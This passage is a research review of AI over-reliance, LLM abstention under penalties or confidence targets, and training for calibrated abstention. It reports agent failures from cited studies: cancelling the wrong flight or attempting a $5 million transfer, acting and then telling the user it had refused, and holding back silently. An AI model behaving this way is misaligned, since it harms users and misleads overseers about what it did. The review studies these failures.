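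*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people decide whether to check AI advice by weighing the effort against the benefit. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route as an explanation, either highlighted on the maze or written out as directions such as "left, up, right, up". Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

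Over-reliance is the share of wrong suggestions that people accept. The paper reports the changes in it as coefficients from statistical models, not as percentages:

| Change | Estimated drop in over-reliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a highlighted route, easy maze | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Adding a highlighted route, medium maze | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Adding a highlighted route, hard maze | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
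| Highlighting the route instead of writing it out, hard maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Paying $0.50 instead of $0.01 per correct answer, hard maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The highlighted route clearly helped only in the hard maze, where solving the puzzle unaided took much more effort than following a line. The written route contained the same information but was no better than no explanation. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. In the study that varied the payment, adding the highlighted route lowered over-reliance by 2.47, while multiplying the reward by 50 lowered it by 0.93. These figures come from separate models, but they suggest that making a check easier can reduce over-reliance more than paying people to try harder.

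A simple inequality captures the idea. If the advice is wrong with probability q, a check exposes an error with probability d, and missing an error costs the checker L, then checking is worth an effort of c when

q × d × L > c

Suppose an AI system's loan recommendations are wrong in 1 case in 50, a check catches 80 per cent of the errors, and each missed error causes the loan officer five hours of trouble. A check saves the officer an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 300 = 4.8 minutes, so the officer will work through a three-minute explanation but not a ten-minute one.

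The applicant could lose a home, which would justify far more checking. But that loss affects the officer's choice only as far as the officer cares about it or the bank holds the officer responsible. A more accurate system also gives the officer less reason to check. If it is wrong in only 1 case in 500, a check is worth less than 30 seconds to the officer, although each remaining error harms the applicant as much as before.

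### Explanations that persuade

The maze's highlighted route works much like the certificates in the LEDA software library, because any error shows up as a line through a wall. Few explanations expose mistakes so reliably. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in earlier studies, where people and AI were about equally accurate, explanations made people accept more advice whether it was right or wrong. In those studies, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. *In search of verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, likewise argues that explanations help mainly when they let people verify the answer.

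Explanations from language models are especially easy to read and often hard to check. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates eight difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. Each of five groups had 25 people, who earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly:

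| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this only for one-sided explanations, because reasoning traces did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. Presenting both sides looks promising, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a seven-point drop could easily be chance.

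People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83 per cent of the time and the full trace 56.5 per cent. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time and judged it correctly 56 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent when they found the trace unhelpful.

Palod and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues. Explanations from language models made people rely more on the models' answers, whether right or wrong, while sources made people rely less on wrong answers. That fits the idea that the effort of checking affects whether people do it, because a source gives the reader something definite to check.

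Tools that list the factors behind a prediction have a similar record. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which people who saw LIME or SHAP explanations were less accurate than people who saw only the raw data. In the paper's own experiments, written versions of SHAP explanations didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks. Language models stood in for human readers in those experiments, so the result may not carry over to people.

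### When wrong answers cost money

Paying people to be right should make them more careful. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose an AI model that nearly always got them wrong. People could decline to answer any question. In three of the experiments, some people gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The experiment with 843 people, which reminded them of the payments before every question, gave these results:

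| Condition | Declined to answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payments | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, payments | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no payments | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, payments | 8% | 16% |

The payments helped a little. People consulted the AI on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3, and got more answers right. But with AI available and money at stake, they still lost about 6 cents a question on average, when they could have lost nothing by declining every question.

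Confidence explains much of this. With these payments, answering is worthwhile only for someone at least 50 per cent sure. In the experiment that measured confidence, having AI available raised it from 38 to 74 out of 100 among people with money at stake. Someone who really is 74 per cent sure should answer unless the penalty is at least about 28 cents. Higher stakes raise the confidence people need before answering, but this helps little if the advice has already made them far too confident.

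Higher stakes can increase reliance on wrong advice. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose a made-up bone disease in computer-generated creatures, with advice from an AI system that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. One group read that the disease was mild and could earn a £1.50 bonus. The other read that it was life-threatening, could earn £4.50 and had to meet a stricter accuracy target. The second group took longer over each case but was no more accurate, and it accepted more of the wrong advice (r = 0.27, a small to medium effect).

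This was a small study, and both groups gave the task's importance a median rating of 5 out of 5, so the stakes may not have felt very different. Johnson suggests that people who couldn't verify their own judgement may have deferred to the AI under pressure, perhaps to share the responsibility. In the maze study, by contrast, a higher reward made people rely less on wrong advice. Half of them saw the highlighted route and half saw only the AI's suggestion, but Vasconcelos and colleagues report one combined figure for the reward's effect on both groups. It is therefore unclear whether higher stakes lead people to check the AI's advice when that is easy and defer to it when checking is hard.

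### From cents to serious harm

These payments are much lower stakes than a lost home or a fatal dose. The experiments can show whether people respond to incentives and which of two formats makes an error easier to see. For example, a line through a wall is easier to spot than a wrong turn in a list of directions, whatever is at stake. But nobody can extrapolate from 50 cents to a patient's life, especially when the studies disagree about whether higher stakes reduce or increase over-reliance.

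Paid laboratory experiments may understate how careful professionals are. A doctor can order another test or ask a colleague, and may lose a licence over a bad mistake. But these experiments may also overstate it, because participants bore the cost of their own mistakes, whereas a loan officer's mistake mostly hurts the applicant. The AI was also wrong at least a fifth of the time, which gave participants much more reason to expect an error than a reviewer has after approving 200 sound recommendations in a row.

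Serious consequences don't by themselves prevent careless thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite surveys that put the rate of diagnostic error in medicine at 10 to 15 per cent and attribute three-quarters of those errors to cognitive causes. There is little direct evidence about professionals using AI when mistakes have real consequences. Johnson notes that even studies with high-stakes tasks usually have no consequences for the people taking part.

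### Making the error easy to find

A longer explanation can make it less likely that anyone finds an error. Suppose a loan officer has 12 minutes for a case, each figure takes two minutes to check against its source, and one figure is wrong. The officer can check every figure if the explanation contains six, but if it contains 60 and nothing shows which ones matter, the officer can still check only six and has a 10 per cent chance of finding the error.

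Leaving out the other 54 figures could hide the mistake instead. A better design starts with the few facts that could reverse the decision, links each to its source, and keeps the rest available. For the refused loan, these facts would be the applicant's income, each debt and the date of each record. Before a deletion, the owner should see when somebody last restored the backup and what has changed since then. The explanation should also give the best reason to think the recommendation is wrong, because adding it takes little effort, although the evidence for two-sided explanations is still weak.

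Another option is to make people think before they see the AI's answer or explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe experiments by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which measures such as a compulsory wait made people accept wrong advice less often, but also correct advice less often. People did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least, so an organisation that chooses its explanations by user satisfaction may choose badly.

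A bank can test how well its officers use explanations by adding a few invented applications with known mistakes to their queues and counting how many mistakes they catch. The officers would be working under their usual pressures, and no applicant would be at risk. If they catch fewer mistakes with a ten-page explanation than with a one-page version, the bank should use the shorter one and keep the longer one on file.

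## Whether current models respond to stakes

Researchers can test a language model's caution more easily than a loan officer's, because they can ask the model the same question many times and change only how serious a mistake would be. A model that responds to the stakes should abstain more often, or check more before acting, when a mistake would be more serious.

Early results were poor. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave models such as GPT-4o multiple-choice questions and told them how many points each outcome was worth. In one setting, a right answer and a refusal both scored zero and a wrong answer lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6 to 42 per cent of the hard science questions. When the researchers offered the same scoring as a pure gamble, with no question to answer, the models refused 93 to 99 per cent of the time. They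 could evidently do the arithmetic but mostly failed to apply it while also answering a question. Asking for the answer, the confidence and the decision in separate prompts helped. With a penalty of 8 points, this cut GPT-4o's average loss on the science questions from 3.2 points to 0.05.

### Penalties from 0 to 100

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) describes a fuller test called RiskEval, which covered ten newer models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), whose expert-level questions the models mostly got wrong; GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions; and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems that the models mostly got right.

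Each prompt offered 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and stated a penalty of between 0 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The model also had to report its confidence. The prompt did not give the confidence threshold that the penalty implied, so the model had to work out that a penalty of 10 requires 91 per cent confidence and a penalty of 100 requires 99 per cent.

The share of questions that the models declined hardly changed as the penalty rose. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, which is appropriate because a bigger penalty doesn't change how likely an answer is to be right. The researchers then added a sentence telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, but this made almost no difference.

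They also calculated what would have happened if an outside rule had made the decision, abstaining whenever the model's stated confidence was below the threshold. These are the results for GPT-5-mini, averaged over penalties of 10 or more:

| Question set | Average stated confidence | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Decisions that fitted its stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score with the outside rule |
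|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 67.0% | 58.0 points | 25.6% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPQA Diamond | 85.9% | 8.9 points | 16.0% | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GSM8K | 98.1% | 2.3 points | 71.1% | 0.003 | 0.022 |

The researchers divided each score by one more than the penalty so that they could average across penalties, and multiplying by the same number turns a score back into points. If the HLE averages held at a penalty of 10, GPT-5-mini would lose 0.537 × 11, or 5.9 points a question, when it made its own decisions, and about 1 point with the outside rule. Even if its typical HLE confidence of 67 per cent were accurate, it would do better to abstain at that penalty, because answering would be worth 0.67 − 0.33 × 10 = −2.63 points on average and abstaining is worth 0.

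The outside rule raised GPT-5-mini's HLE score by 0.45, but the score was still below the 0 it would have got by never answering. Even with the rule, all ten models scored below 0 on HLE at these penalties, because they sometimes stated very high confidence in wrong answers. Much of the gain on HLE therefore came from answering less. The GPQA results are better evidence that models fail to use the information they have about their own reliability. On GPQA, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence was fairly close to its accuracy, but its decisions were consistent with that confidence only 16 per cent of the time.

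The rule could do little to improve scores on the school mathematics, since the answers were nearly always right. It slightly lowered the score of GPT-5-nano, whose stated confidence was too low.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from whatever internal estimate it acts on. They also used only 128 questions at each penalty for HLE and GSM8K. Neither limitation explains why a model would decline about as many questions at a penalty of 100 as at a much smaller one.

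### Stating the threshold

A Google DeepMind study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), had more encouraging results. The researchers first had GPT-4o answer 1,000 four-option factual questions. They recorded the probability it gave to each chosen option, adjusted so that the probabilities matched its accuracy on other questions. They then asked the same questions again, but added a fifth option for abstaining.

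GPT-4o abstained on 57 per cent of the questions, mostly those where its earlier confidence had been low. At about 77 per cent confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Its confidence predicted its choices far better than question difficulty did.

To test whether confidence caused the choice, the researchers changed the activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B, while it read each question. Gemma abstained 66.5 per cent of the time when they added the pattern typical of low confidence at the strongest setting, and 7 per cent of the time when they added the pattern for high confidence.

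Finally, the researchers gave four models a confidence target. They told each model to silently estimate how likely its answer was to be right, answer if the estimate was above the target, and otherwise abstain by asking a more knowledgeable model for help. The models abstained more as the target rose from 0 to 100 per cent.

They followed the target imperfectly. Ideally, one extra point of confidence should make up for one extra point on the target. For DeepSeek the figure was 1.05, which is close to ideal, but it was 0.66 for Gemma, 1.49 for Qwen and 1.80 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also had a strong general tendency to abstain. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, the target at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was

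target = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

If the prompt told GPT-4o to answer whenever it was more than 46 per cent sure, the model would still abstain half the time when it was 80 per cent sure.

Gemma's result depended on a reworded prompt. With the original prompt, it abstained on fewer than 5 per cent of questions until the target reached 80 per cent. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at a target of 100 per cent. They also excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4 per cent of the time when first given the option. The study therefore shows what models can do with a suitable prompt, but doesn't establish how they usually behave.

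### Why the two results differ

A confidence target saves the model from having to calculate the threshold. Given a penalty of 10, the model has to work out that the threshold is 10/11, estimate its confidence and compare the two. With a target of 91 per cent, it only has to estimate and compare, which Kumaran and colleagues prompted it to do. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that models could weigh pay-offs when that was their only task.

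The tests also differed in other ways. Kumaran and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, and a model that abstained could expect help, whereas in RiskEval a model that abstained scored nothing. They also measured confidence from the model's output probabilities, while Wang and colleagues used the confidence the model stated. Both groups tested DeepSeek and Qwen models from closely related families. These models hardly responded to penalties but did respond to targets, which suggests that the task matters at least as much as the model.

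However, stating the target isn't always enough. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested small open models, mostly with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a target of 75 per cent, they abstained on 20 per cent of questions on average. When the prompt also told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91 per cent. But with that instruction, raising the target from 50 to 90 per cent lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points instead of increasing it.

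Testing only one target would have made these models look very cautious. Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare two numbers, but most still barely responded to the target. Larger models may do better. Moon describes an earlier test in which four frontier models abstained more as the target rose, although at targets of 75 and 90 per cent they would have scored higher by never answering.

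The wording of a prompt often matters more than the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the right option from multiple-choice questions, so abstaining was always correct. They set the penalty at 0.5, 1 or 2 points and varied how the prompt invited the model to abstain. According to Moon, the invitation had more effect than the penalty. The prompt also offered 4 points for a right answer, so a model that didn't notice that the right option was missing had good reason to guess at any of these penalties.

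Moon also tested an outside rule for deciding when the models should answer. The rule used the models' own judgement of whether their answers were right, corrected with labelled examples. At a target of 50 per cent, it let the models answer 46 per cent of the questions, and 71 per cent of those answers were right. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered only 7 per cent and scored lower overall. But when Moon fitted the correction on one set of factual questions and applied it to another, the rule could do worse than never answering. A hospital that sets such a rule for dosing advice should therefore fit it on cases like its own.

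A newer model can abstain more often on questions it earlier got wrong and still answer most of them. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, one of the RiskEval models, on 1,000 factual questions in June 2026. The model abstained on 29 per cent of the questions it had earlier got wrong and 8 per cent of those it had got right. Since it had got 91 per cent right, about 69 of its 95 abstentions were on questions it had earlier got right, and it still answered about 63 of the 89 it had got wrong.

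### Looking or asking before acting

Unlike a wrong answer to a quiz question, an agent's mistake can have effects outside the test, such as a cancelled flight or a deleted folder. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) examines what stops an agent from taking such actions on a false assumption. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but two reservations match that name.

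Under their look-or-ask standard, an agent may act only if it has dealt with every assumption behind the request in one of these ways:

- It has seen that the assumption is true, for example because a search that lists every match returns only one.
- It has asked the user, who has settled the matter, for example by naming the reservation.
- It has told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

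The researchers wrote 16 tasks of this kind, each with an irreversible action, and ran them with 36 earlier agents. They ran selected versions with three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The table shows how often the agents took the action:

| What the search showed | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
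| One of two records, with the limit mentioned only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| One of two records, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two records, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

An agent can tell that a request is ambiguous from either a count of two records or a list of two records, but the earlier agents acted much more often after the count. They could have opened the second record with one more search, but most did so in fewer than half of their runs. They acted about three-quarters of the time when they didn't open it, and rarely when they did. The newest models always opened a second record that the search had counted, and then never acted.

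Even the newest models nearly always acted when nothing pointed to a second record. More caution alone would not fix this. If every search returns the same thing whether there are one or two reservations, an agent can't tell the two cases apart without asking the user, so an instruction to be careful can only make it stop more often in both. For example, telling the earlier agents to do only what the user's words authorised cut their rate of acting after a count from 54 to 9 per cent, but they also acted less often when there was only one record and no reason to hesitate.

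What the user says can make a mistaken action less likely or more likely. In another set of tasks, the user asked the agent to, for example, delete a folder, and sometimes added that it was empty when the search showed that it contained one item. Among the 27 agents that reliably acted when the folder really was empty, this false statement cut the rate of acting from 67 to 28 per cent, apparently because it gave them something to check. But when a user said that there was only one reservation and the count was two, the 18 agents that reliably acted on a single match became more likely to act, with their rate rising from 65 to 78 per cent. Earlier agents seem to have checked claims about the record they were looking at but trusted claims about other records.

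Zhao and colleagues also changed a standard customer-service test by adding a second customer with the same name and postcode. The test's original search tool returns only the first match. When that was the wrong customer, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The researchers then replaced the tool with one that returned no account until the user's street address matched. This prevented every such error, and agents completed 66.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 66.0 per cent without the second customer. The new tool depends on the user knowing the address and giving it truthfully.

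### When the action can be undone

Most of these tests measure whether agents check before an irreversible act, not whether they check more when the stakes are higher. One test did vary the stakes. Researchers told 13 earlier agents that the action was reversible and gave them a tool to undo it. Agents that had held back then acted more often. That is reasonable in itself, since a reversible action needs less justification.

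But the look-or-ask standard allows this only if the agent tells the user about the doubt. Twelve of the agents acted after a count of two, but 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs. An undo tool is little use to a traveller who doesn't know the agent may have cancelled someone else's flight.

Another study, *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), found no sign that agents take more care when their actions have lasting effects. It tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has one version in which the agent should act and another with a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two documents that contradict each other. An agent passes only if it acts in the first version and refuses or asks a question in the second, so an agent that always acts, or always refuses, scores zero.

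The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, passed just over 59 per cent of the pairs. On average, the models correctly handled 81 per cent of the tasks where they should act and 59 per cent of those where they should abstain.

About half of the tasks required a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the rest asked only for a report. When the agents should have abstained, they did so in 58.5 per cent of the tasks that required a change and 61.8 per cent of the report tasks. This is an imperfect test of stakes, because a wrong report can do more harm than a misdirected email, and the two groups differed in other ways. But if irreversible effects made agents noticeably more careful, they would probably have abstained more often when the task required a change.

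In some of the failures, the stakes were obviously large. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only the low balance in the simulated account stopped them. McKenzie and colleagues showed that a probe can often detect high stakes from a model's activations, but the model may still not act on that information.

### Refusing too late

In 2.6 per cent of the runs in which an agent should have abstained, it took the action and then told the user that it had refused. In a related failure, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. This would have left the traveller with no flight. Like the PocketOS agent's confession, the models' explanation was correct but came too late to prevent the mistake.

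Agents rarely refused too late overall, but some models did so more often. In tasks that involved changing something and where the agent should have abstained, GPT-5.1 refused too late in 10.1 per cent of runs and GPT-5.2 in 8.6 per cent. A program that blocks the action until the agent has finished its checks would prevent this failure. Grading only the agent's final message could reward it.

Better search results would not have prevented many of the other failures. In tasks where the problem came to light only while the agent was working, 74 per cent of failures occurred after the agent had received the relevant information from a tool and gone ahead anyway. The newest models in the look-or-ask study did much better when a search turned up a sign of a problem, but that study tested them on only a few kinds of assumption. Liu and colleagues also included contradictory documents, broken tools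 and risks that emerge partway through a task.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) attributes part of the problem, which it calls compliance bias, to how developers train and test agents. If a user forgets to say which record to change, an agent that guesses correctly gets full marks on many tests, while one that stops to ask may get none. People who rate answers during training also tend to prefer confident replies that complete the task. Both practices encourage agents to go ahead whatever the stakes.

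### Stopping without giving good reasons

These experiments measure whether a model answers, acts or stops. They show much less about whether it gives a deeper explanation, stronger evidence or an easier way to check its decision when the stakes are higher. For example, a model could refuse every risky request without giving the user a useful reason.

The little evidence available is about whether agents mention a problem at all. In 17.8 per cent of the runs in which they should have abstained, the agents tested by Liu and colleagues held back without saying so. This does no direct harm, but a user may think an email has been sent when it hasn't. Together with the agents that cancelled a reservation without mentioning the second one, this suggests that explaining a doubt is a separate skill from acting on it.

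Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose requiring both. Before an agent takes a consequential step, software would check that the agent has the information it needs, has confirmed the current state of affairs and has permission. If something is missing, the agent would pause and say what it is, then ask for it, run one check or hand the task to a person. For example, if a manager tells an agent to give Sarah a bonus, the agent should ask which Sarah, how much and for what reason, instead of replying that it needs more information. The system would also record what was missing and how the agent dealt with it, so an auditor could read this later.

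In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, this kind of enforcement blocked 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous actions and left the agents usable in 75 to 92 per cent of authorised scenarios. The pauses often came at the right time, but these figures don't measure whether the messages helped anyone make a better decision.

A direct test of justification would keep the case the same and change only the stakes. A model could recommend a digoxin dose first for a classroom exercise and then for a patient who will take it tonight, using the same records, including an out-of-date kidney result. Researchers could check whether the second answer gives the date of each result, recommends a new blood test and helps a pharmacist notice the outdated result sooner. If the second answer is only longer and more solemn, the higher stakes have changed the style of the justification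 without improving its quality.

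## Training and directing models to match effort to stakes

A model that ignores a penalty in its instructions may still learn to respond to one during training. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and use a separate program to set how much work each task gets. Researchers have tried both, almost always on tasks with known answers.

### Putting the target in the question

Language models guess partly because guessing is rewarded. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for answering "I don't know". On those nine, giving an answer with only a 5 per cent chance of being right scores better on average than admitting uncertainty. Training that rewards right answers and treats everything else as failure also encourages guessing.

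Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how sure it has to be. Each question would include a line such as "Answer only if you are > t confident" and state the scoring rule, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. They want these lines added to the tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, in which models fix bugs in real software. They argue that a separate test of honesty would do little while the main rankings still reward bluffing.

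Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it would do. The paper considers this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. It accepts arbitrary or even random confidence targets, as long as the question states them. A model trained this way would learn to follow a target, but somebody else would still have to work out that a drug dose needs 99 per cent confidence and a film quiz needs 30 per cent.

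### One penalty, one attitude to risk

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier training methods that use a fixed penalty for wrong answers. TruthRL takes away 1 point for each wrong answer, so its model should answer whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure. That threshold suits a quiz, but the same model should also answer at 51 per cent when asked about a dose of digoxin, because it was trained with only one penalty. Raising the penalty to 99 would make the model safer on doses but nearly useless for quizzes. Another method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses a separate model for each penalty, and its developers argued that a single model lacks the capacity to serve them all.

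Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train one model to follow many different confidence targets. Their method, Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT), picked a random target for each training question, stated it in wording suggested by Kalai and colleagues, and applied the matching penalty. After training on mathematics problems, a model with 4 billion parameters still refused about as often at every target. It refused too much even at a target of 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and it still gave wrong answers at 100 per cent. The researchers attributed the failure to the noise of training on so many targets together.

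### How the target got lost

Ten months later, He, He and colleagues found a more specific cause and a method for avoiding it, RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets).

ERT used a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

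Suppose a group has six right answers, two wrong ones and no abstentions. At a target p of 50 per cent, the rewards are 1 and −1, the average is 0.5, and a wrong answer falls 1.5 below it. At a target of 90 per cent, the rewards are 1 and −9, the average is −1.5, and a wrong answer falls 7.5 below it. That difference should affect the model's training, but the standard deviation also grows fivefold, from 0.87 to 4.33, so dividing by it gives a wrong answer an advantage of −1.73 in both cases.

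This happens in any group with only two different rewards. If a fraction ρ of the answers earn the higher one, the advantages are

√((1 − ρ)/ρ) for the higher reward and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)) for the lower

The target p appears in neither. Groups in which every answer earns the same reward provide no training signal, because all the advantages are zero. The advantages depend on the target only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these groups were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group size from eight answers to 16 didn't fix ERT.

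RLEC therefore subtracts the average but skips the division. That creates another problem, because the penalty p/(1 − p) grows without limit as p approaches 100 per cent, and a few questions with high targets can then swamp all the others. To tame it, RLEC multiplies every reward by (1 − p)ᵇ:

- a right answer earns (1 − p)ᵇ;
- a wrong answer earns −p(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹;
- an abstention earns 0.

For a model that is right with probability q, the expected reward for answering is (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ × (q − p). This is positive exactly when q is above p, so the model should make the same choices whatever the value of b. What b changes is how strong the lesson is. RLEC starts training with b at 0 and raises it steadily to 1:

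| Target | Right and wrong answers at the start | Gap | Right and wrong answers at the end | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 and −1 | 2 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 and −9 | 10 | 0.1 and −0.9 | 1 |

Early in training, the gap depends heavily on the target, which helps the model tell targets apart. By the end, the gap is the same for every target, and training is more stable. The model's abstention rate swung sharply when b was kept at 0 throughout, and the model never learned to distinguish the targets when b was kept at 1.

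The second result may help explain why a study from the same month was disappointing. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on factual questions with stated targets. Their reward was 1 − p for a right answer and −p for a wrong one, which is RLEC's reward with b fixed at 1. Raising the target from 65 to 85 per cent reduced the share of questions answered by only about two percentage points, and none of the training changes they tried gave a consistent gain. They also trained on only 504 questions, so the reward may not be the only cause.

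### What RLEC achieved

He, He and colleagues trained RLEC on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions with accuracy targets of up to 90 per cent, then tested it on eight sets of questions. With a 4-billion-parameter model, raising the target from 10 to 90 per cent increased the share of questions left unanswered from about 19 to 49 per cent. Accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, still about nine points below the highest target.

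A model with 30 billion parameters did better. The researchers measured how far its accuracy fell below each target, counting zero when it met the target, and averaged this over targets from 0 to 90 per cent. With all the questions pooled, the average shortfall was 0.1 percentage points. The training also did little to reduce the model's ability. When it had to answer every question, it got 64.1 per cent right, compared with 64.0 per cent for a model trained only to answer correctly.

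The pooled figure hides a bad failure on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions. The larger model knew only about 8 per cent of the answers, and its average shortfall was 37 points. It would have scored higher by never answering. A hospital that asked for 90 per cent accuracy and saw the pooled result could be badly misled about the model's accuracy on questions about rare drugs.

The researchers ran each training set-up only once, and the schedule for b isn't clearly the best choice. Keeping b at 0.5 met the targets slightly better in the end, although the model took longer to learn them and was slightly less accurate when it had to answer everything.

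RLEC can respond to small differences in the accuracy target, at least in mathematics. On competition problems, the researchers raised the target one percentage point at a time to 95 per cent, higher than any target used in training, and abstention rose fairly smoothly. Accuracy generally met or exceeded the target. But 95 per cent is far below the 99.996 per cent that the database agent needed before it could delete without asking, so no result of this kind would justify skipping the backup test.

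### Training the stated confidence

The model can instead report how sure it is and let somebody else apply the threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method called RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward is

y − (c − y)²

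The squared term, known as the Brier score, penalises a model least on average when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time loses 0.21 on average if its stated confidence is 70 per cent, 0.25 if it is 50 per cent and 0.30 if it is 100 per cent. Damani and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while RLCR improved it and kept accuracy high, including on kinds of question not used in training.

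RLCR and RLEC have almost the same goal. He, He and colleagues prove that the RLCR reward is twice what a model would earn if it faced every target from 0 to 100 per cent and answered whenever its stated confidence was high enough. In their tests, RLEC came closer to its targets than RLCR with both models, but it earned more overall with the larger model and less with the smaller one.

A stated confidence number lets a doctor choose a different threshold for each patient, but the number may be imprecise. The RLCR model in that comparison gave confidence to only one decimal place, so nobody could tell an answer that warranted 0.91 from one that warranted 0.94.

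Models' stated confidence also tends to cluster near the top of the scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that, before any such training, three models stated confidence below one half for fewer than 5 per cent of their answers, even though many of their answers were wrong. Training with RLCR didn't widen the range much, because a model can learn only from the confidence levels it tries. Accuracy was 39.1 per cent lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower. The researchers had more success when they first showed the model examples covering the whole range of confidence.

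Developers can also train a separate program to choose which of a model's answers to release, as Terven and colleagues did. On trivia questions like those in its training, the program released answers to 30.9 per cent of questions instead of 20.2, and the error rate among the released answers fell from 23.0 to 14.5 per cent. On a different set of questions, releasing no answers would have been better than releasing the ones it chose.

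### Spending effort where failure costs most

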